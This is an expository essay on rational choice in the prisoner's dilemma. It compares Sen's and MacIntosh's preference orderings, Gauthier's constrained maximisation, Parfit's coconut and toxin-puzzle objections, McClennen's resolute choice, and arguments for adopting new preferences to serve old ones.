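q ≥ (P−S)/(R+b−T+P−S).

In the running example, this threshold is 1/b. With a bonus of 2, she values mutual cooperation at 5 and cooperates if she thinks the other player is at least 50% likely to do so. A bonus of 4 lowers the threshold to 25%, and a bonus of 1.25 raises it to 80%. The threshold stays above zero however large the bonus is, because a player who gets the bonus only from mutual cooperation has no reason to cooperate with someone who is sure to defect. Two conditional cooperators will therefore both defect if each expects the other to defect.

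Ao and Wu apply this to a population in which players can't see each other's preferences. If too few players are conditional cooperators, everyone defects, and an observer would see no sign that cooperative preferences exist. If the share of conditional cooperators reaches the threshold, there is also an equilibrium in which they all cooperate, but everyone defecting remains an equilibrium. Hashidate finds something similar among altruists who can't see how altruistic others are. When P−S exceeds T−R, a fully cooperative and a fully uncooperative equilibrium can exist with the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how altruistic people are.

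A dislike of inequality can also make someone a conditional cooperator. Suppose a player loses β for every unit by which she is ahead of the other player, and α for every unit by which she is behind. In the running example, exploiting a cooperator is worth 4 − 3β to her, so she prefers to cooperate with him if β is more than 1/3. She never cooperates with a defector, because that would leave her both poorer and behind. Disliking being behind makes her warier of cooperating when she is unsure what the other player will do. If α and β are both 1/2, she should cooperate only if she thinks the probability that he will cooperate is at least 5/6.

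*Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence on which of these functions fits real people. In its experiment, 96 students in Zürich said what they would do as the second player if the first player cooperated, and what they would do if the first player defected. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 5. About 47% chose to defect in both cases, 38% to copy the first player's move, 9% to cooperate in both cases, and 6% to do the opposite of the first player.

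Additive altruism can't explain the 38%. In this game, an altruist needs an *a* of at least 4/5 to cooperate with a cooperator but only 1/8 to cooperate with a defector, so any altruist who cooperates with a cooperator will also cooperate with a defector. Inequality aversion explains the copiers but none of the people who cooperate with a defector. When Miettinen and colleagues also took into account the students' moves as first player and their stated expectations of others, altruism fitted the behaviour of about 44% of the students, and inequality aversion fitted 60%.

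A third function, with the same number of free parameters as inequality aversion, fitted 82%. It gives the other player's payoff some weight, but less when he is ahead than when he is behind. In the running example, a player with this function is a conditional cooperator if she gives his payoff more than a third of the total weight when she is ahead and less than a third when he is ahead. She is generous to people who have less than she does and not very generous to people who have just taken advantage of her, which seems a fairly ordinary attitude.

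### Macintosh's objections to Sen

Macintosh thinks neither of Sen's orderings is right for a selfish player to acquire. The other-regarding ordering has the same defect as unconditional altruism.

One might try to protect her from exploitation by adding to her selfish ranking instead of replacing it. She would still rank the outcomes DC, CC, DD, CD, but she would have a stronger preference to choose as an other-regarding person would, provided that the other player had the same preference. Macintosh replies that this makes her preferences inconsistent. A preference for cooperating when the other player cooperates is already a preference for the outcome CC. If we put the new preferences first and the old ones after them, CC is both first and sixth on her list, with DC third and fifth. She therefore prefers CC to DC and also DC to CC. He concludes that the new preferences have to replace the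 old ones. (A player might instead keep her selfish preferences and acquire a disposition to act against them, which raises separate problems.)

The assurance ordering does better. An assurance player defects against a selfish one and gets 2, as she would have anyway. If the players can see each other's moves, two assurance players will both cooperate, because either can cooperate first and rely on the other to follow. But Macintosh objects that an assurance player cooperates with an other-regarding one and gets 3, when by her original preferences she would have done better to defect and get 4. Macintosh also objects that players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma choose in secret, so neither can see the other cooperate first.

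Sen thought that two assurance players would have enough assurance to cooperate if they knew each other's preferences and that both were rational. *Preference's Progress* (1991), a companion paper in which Macintosh develops his solution at length, disputes this with an example. Suppose an assurance player values CC at 40, DC at 30, DD at 20 and CD at 10, and thinks the other player is 50% likely to cooperate. Cooperating gives her an expected 25 (half of 40 plus half of 10), and so does defecting (half of 30 plus half of 20).

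The exact tie comes from the even spacing of these numbers. If she valued CC at 60, a 50% chance would be enough to make cooperating better. Even without a tie, two rational assurance players who fully know each other's preferences could both cooperate or both defect, and their preferences don't determine which. Since both like mutual cooperation best, it may be the obvious thing for each to expect. The Zürich students' answers give this some support. On average, those who copied the first player's move thought that 67% of others would answer cooperation with cooperation, when only 47% did. Conditional cooperators seem to tend to expect others to be like them. That helps them cooperate, but it doesn't follow from how they rank outcomes.

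Macintosh connects this with what the philosopher Richmond Campbell called the *circularity problem*. Suppose each player prefers to cooperate if, and only if, the other prefers to cooperate. To know what Row prefers, we have to know what Column prefers, and vice versa. The rule is satisfied whether both prefer to cooperate or neither does, so nothing starts them cooperating. Assurance players do have definite preferences, but their choices are circular, because each will cooperate if she thinks the other will.

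Row currently wants a short prison sentence, so a new preference is useful to her only if having it is likely to shorten the sentence. Valuing cooperation above everything else would let her escape the circle, but it wouldn't do that. She could even make herself blissfully happy whenever she cooperated, whatever happened to her, but if that counted as a success, almost any preference would solve the prisoner's dilemma. Macintosh argues in *Preference's Progress* that utility only measures how much a player prefers one outcome to another, and that a rational player isn't trying to get as much of it as possible.

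### Macintosh's five-part ordering

The preferences Macintosh is looking for must let a player defect against selfish and other-regarding players, must work even if the players choose in secret, and must avoid the circularity problem. He proposes that each player should want the following, from most to least:

1. To defect against anyone who she knows has defected or is likely to, anyone who cooperates unconditionally, and anyone who defects unconditionally.
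2. For both players to cooperate.
3. To cooperate with like-minded players and nobody else. A like-minded player is one who chooses as if his own first two preferences were 1 and 2, and who isn't likely to defect.
4. To defect while a like-minded player cooperates.
5. To cooperate while the other player defects.

The first preference protects her from selfish players and lets her exploit unconditional cooperators. It also applies when she discovers at the last moment that a partner with the right preferences has made a mistake or isn't going to act on them. The second is the outcome she hopes for with everybody else. The third and fourth together mean that she would rather cooperate with a like-minded player than exploit him, which reverses her original ranking for this group only. She still ranks being exploited last.

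Sen's orderings rank only the four combinations of moves, while this one also takes into account what the other player is like. Row can therefore rank defecting against a cooperating Column differently depending on whether Column is a like-minded player or an unconditional cooperator.

Suppose Row meets a like-minded Column, and they can't see each other's moves. Her first preference gives her no reason to defect, since he isn't in any of the groups it covers. Cooperating satisfies her third preference, while defecting can satisfy at best her fourth, so she has enough reason to cooperate. Column can reason the same way, so he will probably cooperate too. That would satisfy her second preference, which gives her a further reason to cooperate.

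*Preference's Progress* argues that this ordering avoids three kinds of circularity. Row's preferences are definite before we know Column's, because the test for being like-minded depends on his first two preferences, not on whether he wants to cooperate with her. She also has reason to acquire the ordering whether or not he does. Finally, she cooperates because of the kind of player he is, so she doesn't need to learn what he will do first.

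The last of these claims is doubtful. Suppose two players have this ordering and each thinks the other is likely to defect. Given the first preference, both will defect, and both will turn out to be right. This is the same bad equilibrium as in the assurance game. Macintosh would presumably say that rational players who know each other's preferences have no grounds for such expectations. But two assurance players have no grounds for them either, and he didn't think this was enough to make them cooperate.

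His ordering differs from theirs in what a player does by default. She cooperates with a like-minded partner unless she has evidence that he will defect, whereas an assurance player needs some reason to think that her partner will cooperate. If it is common knowledge that both players start from that default, they will cooperate. One could remove the bad equilibrium altogether by telling her to cooperate with like-minded players even if they are likely to defect, but she would then have no protection against a like-minded partner who made a mistake.

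The first preference also makes more sense if it is read as conditional, meaning that a player would rather defect than cooperate if her opponent is a defector. *Preference's Progress* describes the new preferences in roughly this way elsewhere. Read literally, the first preference ranks defecting against a known defector above mutual cooperation, so a player who held it should be glad to meet a selfish opponent.

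### What happens when the types meet

The table shows what each player gets when players of four types meet in pairs, if they know each other's preferences but choose their moves in secret. Payoffs are measured by the players' original preferences, with Row's first.

| Row's type | Column selfish | Column other-regarding | Column assurance | Column Macintosh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
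| **Other-regarding** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Assurance** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 or 2, 2 * | 3, 3 or 2, 2 † |
| **Macintosh** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 or 2, 2 † | 3, 3 or 2, 2 * |

\* Two equilibria. For two Macintosh players, mutual defection requires each to expect the other to defect.
† Unclear classification.

It is unclear what happens when a Macintosh player, Row, meets an assurance player, Column. Column neither always cooperates nor always defects. He isn't like-minded either, because he would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, whom a like-minded player would exploit. Row's third preference is to cooperate only with like-minded players, which suggests that she should defect, and Column would foresee this and defect too. But her second preference, which outranks the third, is for mutual cooperation with anyone outside the groups she wants to defect against. On that reading,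 she should cooperate if she expects Column to, and there are again two equilibria. Macintosh would probably favour this reading, because he criticises the assurance ordering by comparing it with one whose holders would cooperate with assurance players.

Suppose Row and Column each choose between staying selfish and adopting Macintosh's ordering. If Column stays selfish, Row gets 2 either way. If Column adopts the ordering, Row gets 2 by staying selfish and 3 by adopting it too, provided that they then cooperate. If they both defect instead, she still gets 2. So she never loses by adopting the ordering, but she gains only if Column adopts it as well. This is much better for her than unconditional altruism, which left her 1 worse off whatever Column did.

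Row still has only a weak reason to adopt the ordering first. If two Macintosh players always cooperate, and Column has a probability p of adopting the ordering, Row's expected gain from adopting it is p(R−P), which is p in the running example. If she is sure that he will stay selfish, she expects to gain nothing. If changing her preferences also lowers her payoff slightly, say by 0.1, she should change only if she thinks he is at least 10% likely to change too. The choice of preferences is then an assurance game. Both players do best if both change, but each would rather stay selfish if the other will. When the loss from changing is small, Row needs little confidence that Column will change, so this is a far smaller obstacle than the original dilemma.

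The assurance ordering has the same advantage. A selfish player who adopts it loses nothing against another selfish player and can get 3 instead of 2 against an assurance player. In this table, the only certain advantage of Macintosh's ordering is the extra 1 a player gets by exploiting other-regarding players. If there are no such players, Macintosh's ordering is better only if it makes cooperation between like-minded players more reliable, which depends on whether the players share its default.

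Macintosh's ordering is the best one to have against selfish and other-regarding players, but he is wrong to claim that it is best against everyone. Suppose Column cooperates only with people who don't exploit unconditional cooperators. Row would then get 3 with either of Sen's orderings, but only 2 with Macintosh's, because Column would defect against her. *Preference's Progress* considers a related case, in which some agents cooperate only with people who have changed their dispositions and defect against those who have changed their preferences. To get their cooperation, Row would have to change her dispositions as well. Macintosh's partial remedy is to make the test for like-mindedness as tolerant as possible, which is why it depends on how the other player chooses and not on the psychology behind his choices. That helps if other people's tests are equally tolerant. Otherwise, players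 who all want to cooperate may first have to agree on which kind of cooperator to become.

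## Adopting a disposition to cooperate while keeping one's preferences

Row might be able to win other people's cooperation without changing what she wants. She would still rank the outcomes selfishly but acquire a disposition, or standing tendency, to choose in a way that sometimes goes against that ranking. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argued that it can be rational both to acquire such a disposition and to act on it.

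He distinguishes two kinds of player. A *straightforward maximiser* always makes whichever choice gives her the most utility. A *constrained maximiser* will give up some utility for the sake of an outcome that is fair and better for everyone, as long as she expects the others to do the same. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, she cooperates with other constrained maximisers and defects against straightforward ones. If each player can see the other's disposition before choosing a move, the argument runs as follows:

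1. Against a constrained maximiser, Row gets 3 if she is one too, and 2 if she is a straightforward maximiser.
2. Against a straightforward maximiser, she gets 2 either way.
3. So if she might meet constrained maximisers, it is rational, by her original preferences, to become one.
4. An act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt.
5. So it is rational for her to cooperate with another constrained maximiser, even though she would get 4 by defecting.

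The table shows Row's payoffs and includes players who always cooperate.

| Row's disposition | Column always defects | Column always cooperates | Column is constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defects** | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Always cooperates** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Constrained** | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The constrained maximiser does as well as the constant defector in the first two columns and better in the third. She does better than the constant cooperator in all three. This comparison follows MacIntosh's reading of Gauthier, in which the constrained maximiser cooperates only where she would otherwise lose the other player's cooperation. She therefore exploits people who cooperate with everyone.

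The constrained maximiser's advantage is less secure on another reading. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, describes her as someone who does her part in the joint strategy the players would have agreed on, provided she can count on the others to do theirs. She can count on a constant cooperator, so she would cooperate with him and get 3 instead of 4. Compared with a constant defector, she gains 1 whenever she meets another constrained maximiser and loses 1 whenever she meets a constant cooperator. She comes out ahead only if constrained maximisers outnumber constant cooperators.

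Constrained maximisation requires a player to give up some payoff, so it is more than a cleverer way of maximising. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, shows this by contrasting the ordinary dilemma with a game in which the players announce their moves to a referee and can keep revising them until both stand by their last announcement. Neither player can exploit the other in that game, because the victim would revise his move, so even straightforward maximisers cooperate. In the ordinary dilemma, a constrained maximiser gives up 1 unit of payoff by cooperating, but she benefits from her disposition because partners who would otherwise have defected cooperate with her.

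Some critics think it is incoherent for Row to prefer exploiting Column and yet freely cooperate with him. Sugden replies that Row's payoffs can represent what she would choose if the outcome were up to her alone. That definition doesn't settle how she must choose when the outcome also depends on Column, so we need an argument to show that cooperating is irrational.

The assumption that dispositions are visible is also more demanding than it looks. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that the players' ability to detect dispositions must itself be common knowledge. Column may see perfectly well what Row is like, but if she doesn't know that he can, she has no reason to expect a reward for changing. (Gauthier's own claim is more modest, requiring only that constrained maximisers be numerous enough and reasonably good at recognising each other.)

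### When the other player is choosing too

In Gauthier's argument, Row takes everyone else's disposition as fixed and picks the best disposition for herself. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that this fits only a single reasoner who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If two rational players face each other, both will choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, similarly asks what happens if a player thinks other people's dispositions may depend on her own.

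If Row and Column choose their dispositions at the same moment, their incentive to change is as weak as it was with MacIntosh's ordering, because neither gains by changing alone. Row can do better if she chooses first and Column sees the result before choosing his own disposition. If she becomes a constrained maximiser, he gains by becoming one too. But she could be greedier and acquire a disposition to cooperate 60% of the time with anyone who is certain to cooperate with her, and otherwise to defect. Column then expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 by becoming a reliable cooperator, more than the 2 he gets if both defect. Row expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4, more than the 3 she would get as a constrained maximiser.

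Gauthier could answer that constrained maximisers insist on fair terms, so a greedy player would get only 2 from them. That is true if Column is already a constrained maximiser. If he has not yet chosen his disposition, he would do better to accept her terms than to insist on fairness. Gauthier's disposition is therefore best for someone joining people who already have it, as Franssen's objection suggests, but it need not be best for someone whose choice will influence which disposition others adopt.

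Sobel also shows that constrained maximisers need not exclude others from the benefits of their cooperation. In his three-player dilemma, two of them cooperate although they know that the third player, a straightforward maximiser, will defect. The two cooperators get 3 each. If one of them were a straightforward maximiser instead, she would get 2, because she would defect and the other would no longer find it worthwhile to cooperate. These two players therefore gain by being constrained, but the third benefits from their cooperation without being constrained.

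### Going back on the disposition

MacIntosh objects to the step from a rational disposition to a rational act. Before Column chooses his move, Row's disposition can benefit her, because it may lead him to cooperate. Once he has chosen, it can only make her cooperate too, which lowers her payoff by 1. The most useful disposition for her at that point is to defect. If acts are rational when they express useful dispositions, she should then adopt that disposition and defect. Column can foresee this, so he has no reason to cooperate in the first place.

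Row could avoid this by making her disposition irrevocable. Column could then rely on it, and both would get 3. But MacIntosh thinks the disposition would cause her to cooperate without making her cooperation rational. The principle that required her to adopt the disposition would still require her to drop it after Column had chosen, even though she couldn't. He considers the reply that nobody is irrational for failing to do the impossible, but answers that demanding the impossible is a fault in Gauthier's principle, not in Row.

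In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) presents this as a dilemma about what a disposition is. It might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that works whatever the player wants at the time. Her cooperation is then not voluntary, and it isn't rational either, because Gauthier defines rational choice as the fullest satisfaction of present preferences. Or the disposition might be a new preference for cooperating with certain people. Her cooperation is then voluntary and rational, but she isn't constraining herself, because she is doing what she most wants. MacIntosh favours the new preference and builds his own solution on it.

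He also considers four ways of stating Gauthier's principle, and argues that each of them ends up supporting defection:

- *A choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that it maximises to adopt.* After Column has chosen, this is the disposition to defect.
- *A choice is rational if it fits the disposition that it maximised to adopt for that choice.* Row had reason to adopt a cooperative disposition for this choice, but she later has reason to adopt an uncooperative one for the same choice. At best the principle supports both acts. MacIntosh thinks the later disposition should win, because it takes account of her present circumstances.
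- *A choice is rational if it expresses the disposition that it is best to have overall.* He takes "overall" to mean from now on, and what is best from now on changes when Column has chosen.
- *A choice is rational if it follows from a commitment that the player had to make to gain an earlier advantage.* This is meant to hold Row to her word. But by committing herself to defect after Column has chosen, she can secure a further advantage, so the principle supports that commitment as well.

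MacIntosh concedes that a principle could avoid the problem by counting only the disposition it was rational to adopt before the other player chose. Cooperating might then be a free and rational choice. His objection therefore shows only that a disposition's usefulness varies over time, and that Gauthier needs a reason to judge Row's act by how useful her disposition was earlier.

### The threat-ignorer and the coconut

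In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, completed in 1994, Parfit argues against the same step using dispositions that turn out badly. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is like. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other becomes a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to threats, because threatening such a person is pointless. This is reasonable, but he is unlucky. In a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the threat-ignorer hands over a coconut.

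If it is rational to act on any disposition that one had good reason to acquire, the threat-ignorer should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this, but later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the player still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. A threat-ignorer facing death no longer has reason to believe this.

Parfit then supposes that the disposition saved the man's life some time ago, and that a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Acquiring the disposition was still good for him on the whole, because he would otherwise have died earlier. On Gauthier's revised view, he should therefore refuse and be killed. Parfit suggests a further revision, on which it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. This avoids the conclusion that the man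 should let himself be killed, but it no longer supports cooperation when the disposition has already provided its benefits.

The table shows whether each principle supports the act. The principles differ in when the disposition has to be useful.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if the agent ... | Cooperating with a constrained maximiser | Refusing the coconut | Refusing it when the disposition once saved his life |
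|---|---|---|---|
| had good reason to acquire it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| still has reason to think that acquiring it was good for her | Yes | No | Yes |
| has reason to think that having it is good for her now | Not once it can no longer affect the other player | No | No |

Any of these principles that supports cooperation also supports a needless death in at least one version of the story. Parfit also rejects the excuse that a sufficiently strong disposition leaves no choice. If the threat-ignorer can't bring himself to hand over the coconut, only his own disposition stops him. He may not deserve blame, but that doesn't make his refusal rational. The same reply applies to a player who defends her cooperation by saying her disposition was irrevocable.

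In another of Parfit's examples, adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Taking it is rational because threatening him becomes pointless. But while drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replies that such acts help because they convince the robber that the man is immune to threats. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. He concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

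### Gauthier's later test

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, shifts attention from dispositions to ways of deliberating. He returns to Hume's two farmers, but one now plans to retire to Florida after the harvest, so he doesn't need to worry about his reputation. His neighbour will help him only if he sincerely assures her that he will help in return. If at each moment he does what is best for him from then on, he knows he won't return the help, so he can't sincerely say he will, and he loses her help.

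Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it does for a person's life, including the acts it makes possible. He proposes that an agent should choose the best act compatible with her earlier commitments, as long as she still expects to do better than if she had made no commitment. Otherwise the commitment no longer binds her.

In the running example, suppose Row gets Column to cooperate by assuring him that she will too. Keeping her word gives her 3, more than the 2 she would have had without the assurance, so she should cooperate. If she learns that he is defecting after all, cooperating would give her only 1, and she may defect. The test also answers MacIntosh's complaint about conflicting commitments. A new commitment to defect would conflict with the one she has already made, so the test rules out adopting it while the first one still binds.

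Gauthier applies the test to Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*. A scholar who is very good at detecting intentions will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. If you have the intention at midnight, you get the money before morning, whether or not you then drink. Kavka thinks drinking would be irrational, and that a rational person who knows this therefore can't form the intention. Gauthier thinks you should form it and then drink, because a day's illness with a million dollars is better than neither.

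Gauthier points out that it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timed device to administer the toxin, if that would convince the scholar that you will take it. Making up your mind to drink would be less trouble. An opponent can agree that making up your mind would be better and still see no reason to drink in the morning. Gauthier finds it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin", but this nearly restates the disagreement. Parfit would say that being such a person is useful but that drinking is irrational.

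The test makes some useful commitments impossible. Suppose Row would get 5 without her neighbour's help. If they help each other, she has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, so she expects 6.4. She would like to assure him that she will return his help whatever happens. But if she is unlucky, keeping her word would leave her with 0 instead of 5, so under the test she doesn't have to keep it. Her neighbour gets 10 if he helps and she returns his help, and 0 if she doesn't. With an 80% chance that she will, he expects 8 from helping her. He gets 9 if he never helps her, so he refuses.

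Gauthier's remedy is to judge whole policies. Row can rationally keep a promise that has turned out badly if she is still better off than she would have been without her policy of keeping such promises. A firm can carry out a costly threat against a competitor if its threats have been profitable overall. But nobody can rationally carry out a threat if the harm to themselves would outweigh the benefit of the whole policy. Gauthier therefore withdraws his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. He also admits that no account of rational deliberation can guarantee that a person's choices will look best from every point in time.

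Parfit's second coconut story remains a problem for the policy test. If the threat-ignorer would have died long ago without his policy, he is better off for having had it, even if following it now kills him. Gauthier could reject policies this inflexible, but Parfit stipulates that any exception would have made the policy less useful. And if exceptions are allowed whenever an act would leave the agent worse off, it is hard to explain why a player should keep her word in a one-shot dilemma.

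### Resolute choice

McClennen argues that Row can cooperate without acting against her preferences. A *resolute* player adopts the best available plan, and then prefers to carry it out because it is her plan. If intentions are visible, Row can't plan to exploit a trusting Column, because he would see this and defect. She can still plan for both to cooperate, which gives her 3 instead of 2. When she moves, she still ranks the outcome worth 4 above the one worth 3, but she prefers the act of cooperating because the plan calls for it. McClennen therefore thinks it may be misleading to call her constrained, since she does what she most prefers at the time.

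This gives Row her own reason to cooperate, without appealing to the good of the group. But it requires her preferences between acts to depend on what she has planned as well as on the outcomes the acts would now bring about. Many theorists regard preferences that vary with context in this way as irrational. McClennen agrees that some are, such as preferences that change with how someone describes the options, but he argues that others are rational because they are useful. Parfit's examples cast doubt on inferring rationality from usefulness. Resolute choice is closer to a change of preferences than Gauthier's original proposal was, and MacIntosh says that his own solution can be read as an elaboration of McClennen's.

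Players might instead reason about what they should do together. Sugden describes two footballers who must each go left or right without talking. Their team has a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. If each asks only what he should do given what the other will do, neither has a decisive reason to go right. If they ask what "we" should do, the answer is clearly that both should go right. Sugden sees constrained maximisation as a form of this reasoning. However, each footballer wants to go right if the other does, whereas Row would gain by defecting even if the other player cooperated, so she needs a further reason to follow the joint answer.

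According to Uzan-Milofsky's *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (2006), from 1993 on Gauthier no longer defended the details of his 1986 theory and turned to McClennen's idea of resoluteness. He also came to think that a theory of cooperation should start from an assurance game, where the problem is trust, rather than from the prisoner's dilemma. Hurley's review of Gauthier's collected papers, *Rational Deliberation*, explains that in his last essays Gauthier went further and gave up the idea that only maximising acts are rational. He argued that rational players should aim for a Pareto-optimal outcome, one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, and that cooperating in the dilemma is therefore rational in itself.

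That view removes the awkward step from having a disposition to cooperate to acting on it. But it rests partly on the observation that both players do better if both cooperate, which Parfit's egoists could accept without seeing any reason to cooperate themselves.

### How a player would acquire the disposition

Even if acting on a cooperative disposition would be rational, a selfish player needs some way to acquire it. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* argues that Gauthier specifies no mechanism for this. Uzan-Milofsky argues that calculation alone won't make people internalise a constraint, since they will naturally follow their own interests when these conflict with the common good. In *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis (2012) calls constrained maximisation unrealistic mainly for this reason.

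Gauthier holds that we can't intend to do something that we expect to be irrational, so a player can't decide to become a constrained maximiser unless she first believes that cooperating is rational. He originally argued that a self-interested person has reason to adopt this belief, because her life will go better if she does. Parfit replies that it is hard to believe something merely because the belief would be useful, so she might need hypnosis or drugs.

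The belief's usefulness also doesn't show that it is true. Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter that it recommends believing Gauthier's. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality, and agreed that the reward wouldn't make those beliefs true.

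In 1994, Gauthier answered that the comparison with belief is misleading. Beliefs aim at truth, which doesn't depend on how we form them. He denies that acts have a similar standard independent of rational deliberation, and he judges deliberation by how much it helps us achieve our aims. If he is right, a player who learns to deliberate in this way hasn't deceived herself. His opponents think acts do have such a standard, namely whether the act best serves the player's aims when she performs it. By that standard, a constrained maximiser makes a mistake every time she cooperates.

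Upbringing is a more familiar mechanism than drugs or hypnosis. In a passage of his book that MacIntosh quotes, Gauthier expects society to teach people to feel guilty when they act as straightforward maximisers. For Gauthier, these feelings only support conduct that is already rational. But if a player's guilt outweighs the 1 she would gain by defecting, she now prefers to cooperate, so her preferences have changed.

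## Adopting new preferences for the sake of the old ones

A player who prefers to cooperate doesn't need to constrain herself to do it. But why would a selfish player choose to adopt that preference, and why would she keep it once the other player had cooperated? MacIntosh answers both questions with the ordinary theory of rational choice, on which a player should always do whatever best serves the preferences she has at the time.

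Like Panchekha, MacIntosh treats the dilemma as a game with two steps. Each player first uses her original preferences to decide which preferences to adopt, knowing that the other player will see the ones she adopts. She then chooses her move based on her adopted preferences.

If Column has already adopted MacIntosh's five-part ordering, Row gets 3 by adopting it too and 2 by staying selfish, so by her original preferences she should adopt it. She then prefers cooperating with Column to exploiting him, so she cooperates. At both steps she makes an ordinary maximising choice, based on the preferences she has at the time.

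This reasoning relies on a general test for preferences. V(Q) is how well Row's current preferences would be satisfied if she had the preferences Q. Her current preferences, P, pass the test if V(P) is at least as high as V(Q) for every alternative Q. In the example, V(P) is 2 but V is 3 for the five-part ordering, so her selfish preferences fail. MacIntosh concludes that a choice is rational if it best satisfies preferences that pass the test.

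The result depends on Row's circumstances. If Column were going to defect whatever Row wanted, Row would get 2 either way, and her selfish preferences would pass. The test also doesn't settle what people should want to begin with. Someone born with a taste for chocolate and someone born with a taste for anything but chocolate can both pass. Many philosophers since Hume have thought that reason can't criticise a person's basic preferences at all. MacIntosh's test allows one criticism, that a preference gets in the way of its own satisfaction.

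### Why the adopted preferences last

Suppose Column has cooperated, and Row can change her preferences again before she moves. For simplicity, let her adopted utility function assign 4 to cooperating with a like-minded player and 3 to exploiting him, the reverse of her original values.

| What Row does next | Value by her original preferences | Value by her adopted preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her new preferences and cooperates | 3 | 4 |
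| Changes back and defects | 4 | 3 |

She would have changed back at this point if she still had her original preferences. But she now decides by her adopted preferences, according to which changing back would lose her 1. So MacIntosh's objection to Gauthier, that a player has reason to drop her disposition once it has influenced Column, doesn't apply to her.

One might object that Row adopted her new preferences only to get a shorter sentence, so she should lose interest in them once they can no longer help her get one. A student who wants good grades only to get into graduate school may well stop caring about grades once she is in. MacIntosh (1992) replies in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* that we should separate the reason for acquiring a preference from what the preference is for. The student wants grades because of what they lead to. Row acquires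 her new preference for a selfish reason, but it is a preference for cooperating with like-minded players for its own sake.

His main example is nuclear deterrence, where this reply has much grimmer results. A ruler wants as little harm as possible, and an enemy is more likely to attack if the ruler wouldn't retaliate. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation would add 50. If the chance of an attack is 50% when the ruler wouldn't retaliate and 1% when he would, the expected harm is 50 units in the first case and 1.5 in the second. A ruler who hates harm should therefore come to want to retaliate if attacked. If the enemy attacks anyway, the ruler retaliates, and he has no reason to regret having changed his preferences, because he now judges that change as someone who wants to retaliate.

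One could defend Parfit's threat-ignorer in the same way if he had come to prefer dying to giving in. In both cases the agent acts rationally by the preferences he has when he acts. But the act is still just as bad by the preferences he started with, and the most one can say for it is that he took the risk into account when he changed them.

### Whether preferences can change on demand

MacIntosh thinks that an ideally rational person's preferences would change as soon as she saw the advantage of having different ones. Preferences often change this quickly for other reasons. Someone who loves Fellini's films immediately wants to see tonight's film when she learns that he directed it. Similarly, a person who sees good evidence that it's raining doesn't need a method for getting herself to believe it.

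MacIntosh discusses a weak point in the comparison with belief. Evidence of rain is a reason to think that it's raining, but the million dollars in Kavka's toxin puzzle seems to be a reason only for wanting to want to drink the toxin, since it doesn't make the toxin any more attractive. People can want to want something without wanting it, as when someone tries to like jogging and fails. MacIntosh answers that in such cases the advantage of wanting something is itself a reason to want it. But that is more or less the point in dispute, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who agrees with Kavka about the puzzle.

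His fallback is more convincing. If seeing the advantage isn't enough to change Row's preferences, she can change them by taking a pill, undergoing hypnotherapy, or spending time with people who already have the preferences she needs. She should do this if she would gain more from the change than she would lose by making it. People who can't change have an excuse for staying as they are, but they should plan accordingly. Someone who knows she could never want to drink the toxin shouldn't agree to buy a house with the million dollars.

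Kavka accepted that it might be rational to arrange such a change, but he thought that making it would corrupt the person. MacIntosh agrees about two kinds of change, because a person is irrational if she ends up acting against her own preferences or if her new preferences contradict old ones she has kept. But if her new preferences are consistent and she acts on them, Kavka needs a standard that she fails to meet in order to call her corrupt. The only one he offers is her original preferences, and by that standard she was right to change.

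This reply works only if changing serves Row's original preferences, taken together. If she cares more about keeping her character as it is than about a shorter sentence, changing it would be worse for her by her own standard, and she should stay as she is.

Kavka also worried that if Row can justify her preferences only by showing that they serve earlier ones, and those only by showing that they served still earlier ones, it's unclear why satisfying any of them should matter. MacIntosh answers that a preference doesn't need a justification to be reasonable. People start life with some preferences, and having a preference already means caring whether its object comes about. A preference becomes unreasonable only when having a different one would serve it better.

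### Getting what one used to want

If Row gives up a preference in order to satisfy it, it is unclear whether anything can still count as satisfying it. *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (MacIntosh 1993) approaches this puzzle through two offers. Ann has many marbles, and Bob wants as many of them as he can get. She offers him five if he comes to want exactly five, and none otherwise. Bob originally prefers five marbles to none, so he should accept, and afterwards he'll have exactly what he wants.

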